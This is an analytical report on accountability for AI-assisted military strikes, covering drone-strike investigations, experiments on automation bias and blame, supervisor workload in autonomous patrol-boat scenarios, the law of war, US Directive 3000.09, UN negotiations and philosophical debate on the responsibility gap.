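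These findings make the crew look like a weak safeguard, but the strongest argument in the crew's favor is that its members left evidence of how they went wrong. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the recorded radio and cockpit conversations, which the Los Angeles Times had obtained through a freedom of information request. Investigators could compare each message from Florida with the crew's reaction and the pilot's next radio call. They could also question people about the differences. The pilot, for example, explained the use of "possible" and the decision to keep treating the vehicles as a threat.

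Part of that record existed because the crew had more than one person. The pilot and sensor operator spoke their guesses aloud so that they could work together. A pilot working alone with software would have had less reason to explain the prayer stop or the missing rifles to anyone. The software could record all its inputs and outputs, perhaps more completely than a person could recall them, but those records would not show why the pilot had accepted a particular result.

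Even the Uruzgan record has large gaps. The released file contains no interviews with the coordinator or the two sensor operators who worked that shift, although all three were important to the crew's interpretation. The military has withheld the video and released only fragments of the typed messages. The sensor operator who watched most of the journey was relieved for a scheduled break and was absent for the last hour, so the other operator was at the controls during the attack. Investigators never recorded what the two told each other at the handover.

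### Attacks that crews stopped

The military investigates strikes that kill the wrong people, but often does not investigate when a crew notices a mistake and holds fire. Even if crews stopped nine out of ten mistaken attacks, the investigations might still cover only the tenth. The Uruzgan and Kabul cases can therefore show how a second person fails to prevent a mistaken strike, but they cannot be used to estimate how often a second person prevents one.

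A better estimate would need a count of the attacks that crews considered, refused or interrupted. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2010 joint study, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, created a record that also covered "near-incidents". Such a record could help if it included who raised the objection and whether the suspected civilians were in fact civilians. Without those details, researchers could count an enemy who escaped as a civilian saved.

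There is some evidence that aircrews object. In September 2009, the pilots of two F-15 fighters saw crowds around two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked in Kunduz, another Afghan province. The pilots recognised the danger and proposed flying low to scatter the people, but the German commander who controlled authorisation overruled them and ordered the attack. Estimates of civilian deaths ranged from 60 to more than 140.

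In Uruzgan, the helicopter crews stopped the attack only after it had begun, but this may have saved some lives. They could see colour and clothing that the Predator crew had not recognised, which suggests that a closer view from a different place may be a better check than another person looking at the same screen.

The effects of McChrystal's orders provide more indirect evidence. In July 2009 he told commanders to limit airstrikes that might kill civilians, and he pressed them about it almost daily. Deaths from airstrikes fell by more than 33 percent over the next 12 months, according to research cited by Gregory. Some of the decline probably came from people deciding to wait or not to fire. But the figures do not show whether those people were commanders, ground controllers or aircrews, and none of this evidence documents a Predator or Reaper crew calling off a particular strike.

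Gregory cites Larry Lewis's study of military data from 2010 and 2011, which found that drone attacks in Afghanistan were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than attacks by conventional strike aircraft. The difference might come from the drones' crews, their training or the kinds of targets that commanders gave them. Still, it is evidence against assuming that long observation and a two-person crew make drone strikes unusually safe.

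### Strikes in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon does not appear to have released a detailed investigation of any Reaper strike from 2025 or 2026. Its latest annual casualty report, made public in August 2026, covers American operations in 2025. In the report, the Pentagon accepts that three airstrikes in Yemen probably killed 153 civilians and injured 243, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). News accounts of the report do not attribute the strikes to Reapers.

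The deadliest of these strikes, on the port of Ras Isa, killed 80 people. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) ranks the two worst strikes among the largest civilian tolls that any government has officially recognised in recent years. Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, had counted at least 258 civilian deaths in the whole campaign. The military was still assessing 15 other incidents in early 2026, so the military's total could rise.

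The military made these assessments from intelligence, imagery and public reports, without visiting the sites or interviewing anyone. It decided that payments to the families were not appropriate and gave no reason, according to the Associated Press's *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (2026). After Uruzgan, by contrast, investigators had interviewed more than 50 witnesses, including survivors in hospital.

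The change began before these strikes. Since 2014, the military has relied more on casualty assessments that are shorter and less formal than McHale's. Such an assessment can establish that civilians died without determining who misidentified them or who had doubts. Keeping two people in the control station preserves two potential witnesses, but they add little to accountability if investigators never interview them.

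## Experiments on trust in machines and on blame

Investigators of the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes had to infer the causes of a few disasters after the fact, whereas experimenters can give hundreds of people the same wrong advice and count how many follow it. This lets experimenters test whether someone who only approves a machine's choice still exercises judgement. They can also ask people whom they blame when the machine is wrong.

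Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, for instance by approving an attack on a fishing boat that software has labelled hostile. In an omission error, a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

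Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them partly to failures in the automated tracking and identification systems and partly to a practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected that result under extreme stress, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

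### Friend or enemy

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants learned to compare the wings and tail with a guide, then practised on five pictures, with feedback on each. In ten test rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features hidden. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then gave an answer, and participants could change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was a human or a machine, whether it had been extensively tested and trained, and whether it was right.

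Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the rate varied with their knowledge of AI and familiarity with it. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a middling background, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it too much and people who know more have learned when to doubt it.

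The upper end of that curve is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the adviser was sometimes right. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. It is sensible for someone who is guessing to take the advice of a well-tested system.

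The share of changes that replaced a wrong answer with a right one is better evidence of judgement. Among participants who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as background in AI increased. Knowledge of AI therefore seems to have helped people choose which advice to take.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. A statistical model estimated the rates at 18.2 and 8.3 percent for trials in which the AI was wrong. The model adjusted for practice scores,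 which matters because the cadets had got 77 percent of the practice pictures right and the civilians only 52 percent.

The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was still being tested. The civilians' rates were almost the same in both cases. Kahn and colleagues think military training and lessons about AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they did not test this. The civilians had also answered three years earlier, before chatbots became common.

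Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and Kahn and colleagues conclude from this that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45 percent figure is probably too high. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 percent of all rounds included AI advice, so about 519 of the easier rounds would have included it. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it appears to include those in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept that answer would then be counted as having rejected the advice.

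The experiment could measure only commission errors, because participants always received advice before they could change an answer. Omission errors may be just as dangerous for someone who supervises patrol boats. If the software classifies an attacker as a fishing boat, it raises no alarm, and the supervisor has no particular reason to look.

### When people can see for themselves

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much heavier reliance on a machine. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change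 their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's introduction included a warning that it could make mistakes, but its opinions were in fact random.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online. In the laboratory, 72 percent of first answers were right, but only 54 percent of final answers were when the robot had disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than chance. A humanlike appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 65 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer as text, compared with 68 percent for a talking humanoid.

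Participants kept some caution about killing, since they were less willing to change a first answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy". Those who kept their first answer had felt more confident in it beforehand. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military identification and that their participants were civilians.

People in a 2020 experiment seem to have trusted AI because they thought it infallible. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* reports that participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group. Practically nobody chose person C unaided, but 35 percent did after hearing that an AI had. Several explained that AI does not make mistakes. People followed Holbrook's robot even after a warning that it was fallible, so giving operators such a warning may not be enough.

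Trainee officers in Australia reacted quite differently in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues. The 81 trainees watched short clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops with a weapon, a camera or a phone. They aimed a simulated remote gun with a mouse and had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

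The labels, whether correct or incorrect, made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly. In one series of clips, the trainees made far more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than when the stranger held a rifle, which is the kind of mistake a correct label should prevent. Dobos and colleagues could have missed a modest effect, because the 81 trainees made at most 972 decisions, and these were divided among four analyses.

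The trainees and Holbrook's participants likely responded differently because the trainees could look at the object themselves, while Holbrook's participants had only a memory of a symbol. Dobos and colleagues had also told the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may have led the trainees to ignore them, but this explanation is less likely because Holbrook's participants had a similar warning. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits its conclusion from the same experiments to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes.

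Drone crews often have less information, as with the unclear video in Uruzgan. A "rifle" label would probably have had the most influence there, because the crew could hardly have told if it was wrong. It could also have caused the kind of confirmation bias that misled the strike cell in Kabul.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But in Holbrook's own experiments, participants gave an answer before they heard the robot's, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Thinking first may help only if people can still check the evidence after they see the advice.

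### Approving a strike

The experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) come closest to a real targeting decision. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that a military uses to recommend targets. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

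In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI. The difference was greatest when the strike was likely to cause heavy civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

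This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a human's, but weaker evidence that they check either one properly. Someone could approve the AI's targets a little less often than an analyst's and still approve most of them without much thought. Participants may have used the extra detail to judge the recommendation, or they may simply have found a longer explanation more convincing. Giving them detailed explanations for wrong targets would help show which.

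Service members in the United States also seem to be selective about working with AI. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which their willingness to do so depended on technical, operational and oversight conditions. But attitudes reported in a survey may not hold during a night shift. Horowitz and Kahn's participants made ten identifications and the Australian trainees watched 12 clips, whereas a supervisor might approve correct recommendations for months before a wrong one appears.

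### How many decisions one person can check

Even a supervisor who is sceptical of a machine's advice needs time to check it. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answer after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. The increase after human advice was about 4 points, so the difficulty made people rely more on both kinds of adviser. The harder rounds gave people less time and also hid the aircraft better, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown.

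Militaries are using AI to make many more targeting decisions with fewer people. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a 20-person team using the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI targeting software, did work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. If both teams handled the same number of targets, each person on the smaller team handled 100 times as many as each person on the larger one.

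Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI that finds 50 a day. A team that reviewed targets one at a time, day and night, could spend more than three and a half days on each target from the human process but less than half an hour on each one from the AI. His main concern is that armies now leave many lawful targets alone partly because they cannot attack them all, so more capacity could mean much more destruction even if every target is lawful.

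The same problem arises when one supervisor receives alerts from ten patrol boats. The numbers here are illustrative. Each boat sends six alerts an hour identifying a vessel as hostile, which the supervisor must confirm, and 5 percent of the alerts are wrong. The supervisor spends 42 minutes of each hour on them, which matches the 70 percent workload limit from the fan-out studies. The supervisor catches 90 percent of the wrong alerts when there is plenty of time, but only 30 percent when rushed.

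| | Two boats | Ten boats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts per hour | 12 | 60 |
| Time for each alert | 3.5 minutes | 42 seconds |
| Wrong alerts per hour | 0.6 | 3 |
| Wrong alerts the supervisor catches | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong alerts the supervisor approves per hour | 0.06 | 2.1 |

With five times as many boats, the supervisor approves 35 times as many wrong alerts, although the software is just as accurate as before.

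More accurate software would reduce the number of wrong alerts that a supervisor approves. If only 0.5 percent of alerts were wrong, ten boats would send 0.3 wrong alerts an hour, so even a supervisor who caught none of them would approve far fewer than 2.1 an hour. But that supervisor would no longer be a safeguard. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies, so a supervisor may catch a smaller share of the errors as the software improves.

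The rules for unchecked alerts also matter. Suppose the supervisor of ten boats always spends 3.5 minutes on each alert, checking 12 an hour and leaving 48 unchecked. If the boats need approval to fire, those 48 have to wait, and a real attacker might get through. If the boats fire unless the supervisor objects, as the software did after 30 seconds in the most automated version of the MIT simulation, about 2.4 of the 48 would lead to mistaken attacks each hour.

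Commanders can also decide in advance how much error to accept. Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to check people whom an AI system called Lavender had recommended as targets in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect, and that the way operators used the system reflected the confidence levels their commanders accepted. An operator who follows a commander's chosen confidence level is not necessarily showing automation bias. The commander has already made much of the judgement, and better operator training would not change that judgement.

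### Whom people blame

People seem to blame a drone's operator less for a mistake that kills civilians when the machine is more autonomous. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) found this in three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public, reported in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*. They varied the division of control from full human control to full autonomy.

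Participants may have excused the operator simply because they thought the operator had less control. They probably weren't expecting the machine to do the job better, since autonomy had little effect on how reliable they thought the system was.

Whether operators must approve strikes or can only veto them may also affect blame. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the result is the same. Approving a strike is an action, but an operator who can only veto it may kill the same people by doing nothing. A military that moved its operators from approving strikes ("in the loop") to vetoing them ("on the loop") could therefore reduce the blame they face, even if they had as much time and information as before.

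When people blame the operator less, they do not necessarily blame anyone else more. For example, if participants rate each party's blame separately from 0 to 10, the operator's rating could fall from 7 to 4 while the ratings for the commander, the manufacturer and the state all stay at 5. To find out whether blame shifts to others or disappears, researchers need to ask about all of these parties in the same scenario, and probably about the machine too, since people sometimes blame robots.

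There is too little evidence on these other parties to rank them. Zwald and colleagues say that earlier results are mixed and hard to compare because the studies differ. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, note that researchers have mostly studied one agent at a time or a person supervising a machine. Much less is known about blame when a human and a machine each contribute to the harm independently. This could happen if software chose the wrong vehicle and a pilot, who had no part in that choice, fired as a bus was passing.

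The scenarios may also influence the answers. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that experiments on public support have used mostly American respondents and often "terrorist" targets, which may increase approval. Such a target could also reduce blame, because readers may forgive a failed attack on a terrorist more readily than a strike that killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives.

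Operators may behave differently if they expect less blame. Dobos and colleagues describe a worry among ethicists that people defer to machines partly because sharing a decision eases their guilt, and then take less care. The American survey results make this more plausible, but the Australian trainees did not defer to the labels at all. Researchers could test the idea directly by telling half the participants that they will have to explain each approval to an investigator, and comparing how much wrong advice each half accepts.

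The blame people assign in a survey is also different from responsibility for a death. Survey participants read a short account of who did what. After a real strike, the public depends largely on what the military releases, and may never hear about the engineer who tested the software or the commander who gave one supervisor ten boats. People might therefore excuse an operator who had plenty of time and a clear picture, and condemn one who had 42 seconds.

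## Law and moral theory: who answers for a strike

Survey participants can blame anyone in the scenario they are given, but a prosecutor has to show that a particular person broke a particular rule and, for most crimes, what that person knew or intended. Governments wrote the law of war for people who plan and order attacks, and it has no separate category for software that does part of their work.

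### What the law of war requires

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is the fullest statement of an attacker's duties. The United States never ratified it but accepts its core duties as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

The duty of distinction limits attacks to combatants and military objects, such as a warship or an ammunition store. Civilians keep their protection unless they take a direct part in the fighting.

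Proportionality applies when an attack on a lawful target would also harm civilians. The attacker must not proceed if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. There is no agreed formula for weighing the two. The test depends on expectations at the time, so the death toll alone is not enough to determine whether a strike was lawful.

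The duty of precaution covers how attackers make those judgements. They must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that deciding on an attack therefore involves more than identifying a target.

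The protocol requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take these precautions. If a boat selects its own target, the people who sent it out must take them, which means considering in advance every vessel it might meet. This is hard to do well, because the person who activates such a weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where.

In 1900 the US Supreme Court ruled in the *Paquete Habana* case that a navy may not capture coastal fishing boats. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by a group of experts, also exempts small coastal fishing vessels from attack, but only if they are fishing innocently, submit to identification and stay out of the way of combatants. A navy that expects fishing boats to identify themselves needs a way to ask them and understand their answers.

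### Liability and state of mind

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, an attack on civilians is a war crime if the attacker meant to direct it at them. An attack on a military target is a war crime if the attacker knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. Someone who honestly mistakes a fishing boat for a hostile vessel lacks the required intent, even if the mistake was careless.

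Some courts have accepted less than intent. In the case against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians but negligence was not. A reckless person knows about an unjustified risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

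The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court and would normally try its own personnel by court-martial. Under American military law, negligence can be enough for a conviction on lesser offences, such as dereliction of duty and negligent homicide. A careless pilot could therefore be guilty of an offence without being a war criminal, though someone in the pilot's own military has to decide to prosecute.

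Command responsibility makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under their effective control, if the superior knew about the crimes or, under the International Criminal Court's test, should have known. The doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. Software cannot form criminal intent, and a supervisor who makes an honest mistake has not committed a war crime, so the commander is not liable under this doctrine in either case. A commander who knowingly sent out a dangerous weapon may still be directly liable for that decision.

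A state is responsible when its armed forces breach its international obligations. No general rule requires proof that anyone intended the breach, though a particular duty may depend on what people knew. Lawyers disagree about whether killing a civilian by reasonable mistake can be a breach. Many hold that an attacker who took every feasible precaution has broken no rule, in which case the state owes nothing.

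| Form of liability | Who is liable | State of mind | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War crime | Person who orders or carries out the attack | Intent or knowledge; recklessness in some courts | Does not cover an honest mistake |
| Military offence, such as dereliction | Service member | Negligence can be enough | Depends on the military prosecuting its own people |
| Command responsibility | Superior with effective control | Knew or should have known | Requires a subordinate's crime |
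| State responsibility | The state | None in general | Requires a breach, and victims rarely have a court to go to |

That last limit blocked a suit by relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. They had sued the US government and companies that built the ship's air-defence system, and a US appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. Four years later the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

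### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The latest public edition is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how the vehicle steers.

| Category | Who selects the target | Example | Senior review |
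| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Boats that fire only at vessels their supervisor approves | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Software, while an operator can stop it | Boats that fire unless their supervisor objects | Yes, with exceptions for defence |
| Autonomous without supervision | Software, with no operator able to step in | A boat that keeps choosing targets after losing its link | Yes, unless it uses only certain non-lethal force against equipment |

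Under the policy, an operator may select a group of targets at once, such as a particular flotilla. Choosing a type of boat does not count as selecting targets, so an order to attack "any fast boat" would leave the selection to software. The policy exempts munitions that an operator guides by laser, including the Reaper's Hellfires, and unarmed vehicles, however autonomous.

Developers must design every weapon the directive covers so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This standard does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander might exercise that judgment earlier, when deciding where to send a boat, for how long and against what targets. The directive does not specify how much time, information or training makes judgment appropriate, and it bans no type of weapon. Weapons must also complete an attack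 within the time and area their operators intended. If they cannot, they must stop or request new instructions.

Autonomous weapons that need a senior review go through one before formal development and another before entering service. Three officials must approve the weapon at the first review: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. By the second review, the developers must have finished a legal review, set up monitoring and shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when there is an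 urgent military need.

The exceptions to senior review matter for patrol boats because they cover supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vessels against "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. For ships with people aboard, the equivalent exception applies only to time-critical attacks or saturation attacks, in which many weapons arrive at once. The exception for uncrewed vessels has no such limit, and it does not address whether a boat with people in it counts as materiel. A navy could perhaps use it for a group of boats that fire on approaching vessels unless their supervisor objects, the arrangement in which unchecked alerts do the most harm.

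Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on intent. It does if it is "intended" to attack only targets that an operator has selected, so the same hardware and software could be classified either way depending on how the military plans to use it. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. Targeting software like Maven would then be subject to weapons rules even if a person fired every weapon.

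The reviews have also confused the people who had to use them. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders treated them as a barrier to developing any autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update to the directive, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that it was meant partly to make the policy clear to people inside and outside the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) recognised that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and accountability problems.

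### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon had published nothing new by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language account of reporting by The Washington Post.

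The memorandum's section on accountability lists obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but does not specify who answers for a mistaken strike. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable and to operate within the law, and the updated directive must respect the chain of command. Either requirement could support a strict or a loose rule on targeting.

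Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned whether 90 days was enough to study the risks and asked how the new version would keep autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved its own rules.

A revision of US targeting doctrine in April, which the Pentagon did not release, suggests which way policy is moving. It anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. Such systems would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" if militaries rely on AI alone. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human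 is always in the loop for critical decisions. That statement describes current practice, so it can be consistent with the doctrine's plans.

A written standard also needs people to apply it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey, published by GAO in October, of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09, so the survey does not show that any autonomous weapon skipped its review. But without monitoring, it would be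 harder to establish later what a commander should have known.

### The United Nations talks

International rules are further behind. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has no protocol on autonomous weapons, and states have not agreed on an international definition of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The general law of war still applies to these weapons.

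At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, the convention's members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That was less than most participants wanted. In October, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, and Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a finished, binding one by the end of the year.

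The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects nobody can predict. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) says the outcome only puts off the problem, since the eventual rules may be optional.

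The draft had already become weaker. RTVI, citing the Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats had several provisions removed on 4 September, the last day of a closed session. One would have required a person to check targets chosen by AI before a strike, and others would have required the systems to work predictably and reliably. Even a binding treaty based on the remaining text might therefore leave the fishing boat's crew without the protection they most need.

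### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have argued that even under good laws, there would be some deaths for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), a paper about learning machines in general. Matthias holds that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about how it works and can control it. A learning machine changes its own rules as it gains experience. At some point neither its makers nor its operators can predict or control what it will do, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible. Matthias concludes that because society is unlikely to give up such machines, it will face harms that nobody can fairly answer for.

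Matthias's argument is weakest for weapons at the step about learning in use. A military can train the software beforehand, freeze it and test that version. Directive 3000.09 requires new testing if the software changes after its main operational tests. Frozen software can still behave in ways its makers didn't expect when it encounters a boat unlike any in its training data. But the makers can measure how often it goes wrong in tests, which gives them some of the knowledge that Matthias says they lack.

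In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war by imagining an aircraft whose AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. His first premise is that fighting a war justly requires somebody to be answerable for the deaths in it, partly because anything less would show contempt for the people killed. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller dispute this premise in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). All engineered products fail sometimes, and Simpson and Müller argue that a death within a fair tolerance for failure does not make it wrong to use the product. The Kabul strike counts against applying the premise only to machines, since human mistakes killed ten people there and officials found nobody to punish. Someone who finds that outcome unacceptable could reasonably keep Sparrow's premise and apply it to human crews as well.

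Sparrow then rules out holding the programmers responsible. They may have warned the military that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case responsibility passes to whoever decided to use it anyway. Also, the more autonomous a system is, the more it will make choices that its programmers did not predict. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their grown children do.

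The comparison with parents is not very convincing, because a company, unlike a parent, runs thousands of tests on its product before selling it to a navy. A company that hid a known defect or skipped tests on fishing boats would be at fault however the software behaved later. Sparrow's point about warnings is stronger, and American law partly supports it. Since *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor has usually avoided liability for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

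The contract terms the government sets also affect the programmer's share of the responsibility. In 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI. According to Arms Control Today, it took coercive steps against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. If suppliers cannot restrict how the military uses their software, the military should bear more of the responsibility for that use.

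Sparrow next rules out the commander. Officers accept responsibility when ordinary weapons miss, but an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so its choices do not follow from the officer's orders in the same way. Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for them.

The usual reply is that the officer is responsible for deploying something unpredictable, just as someone who releases a dangerous dog in a playground is to blame even without knowing which child it will bite. If the officer knew that the weapon might attack civilians and sent it into waters full of fishing boats without good reason, its unpredictability makes the decision worse. This reply covers many cases, but it depends on what the officer knew. If tests had shown the weapon to be safer than a human crew, using it may have been reasonable, and the officer would not be to blame for the rare death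 that followed. The reply also fails if someone gave the officer false test results, though whoever falsified them would then be responsible.

The last candidate is the machine. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishing a thing that cannot suffer is meaningless. Few people dispute this for existing weapons. A navy can scrap a boat or delete its software, but nobody would think that justice had been done. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are not fully responsible for their choices even though their officers do not fully control those choices. Having ruled out all three candidates, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

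That conclusion also assumes that one of the three must bear all the responsibility. Marcus Schulzke's *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) rejects this assumption, arguing that the people who design a weapon, set its limits and order its use can share responsibility. Militaries already share it this way for human soldiers, whose choices depend on training and orders. The danger is that each person's share becomes so small that nobody is punished. Sharing works better if the military assigns duties beforehand, for instance by naming the officer who must approve the number of boats per supervisor.

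In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposes that a state should have to pay, regardless of fault, when an autonomous weapon it uses causes a serious violation of the law of war. Such a violation could happen without anyone acting wilfully, so criminal law would not apply. Crootof compares these weapons with the machines of the Industrial Revolution, whose accidents led courts to develop modern law on compensation. In a 2022 article, she extended her proposal to civilian harm from lawful attacks, with or without autonomous weapons.

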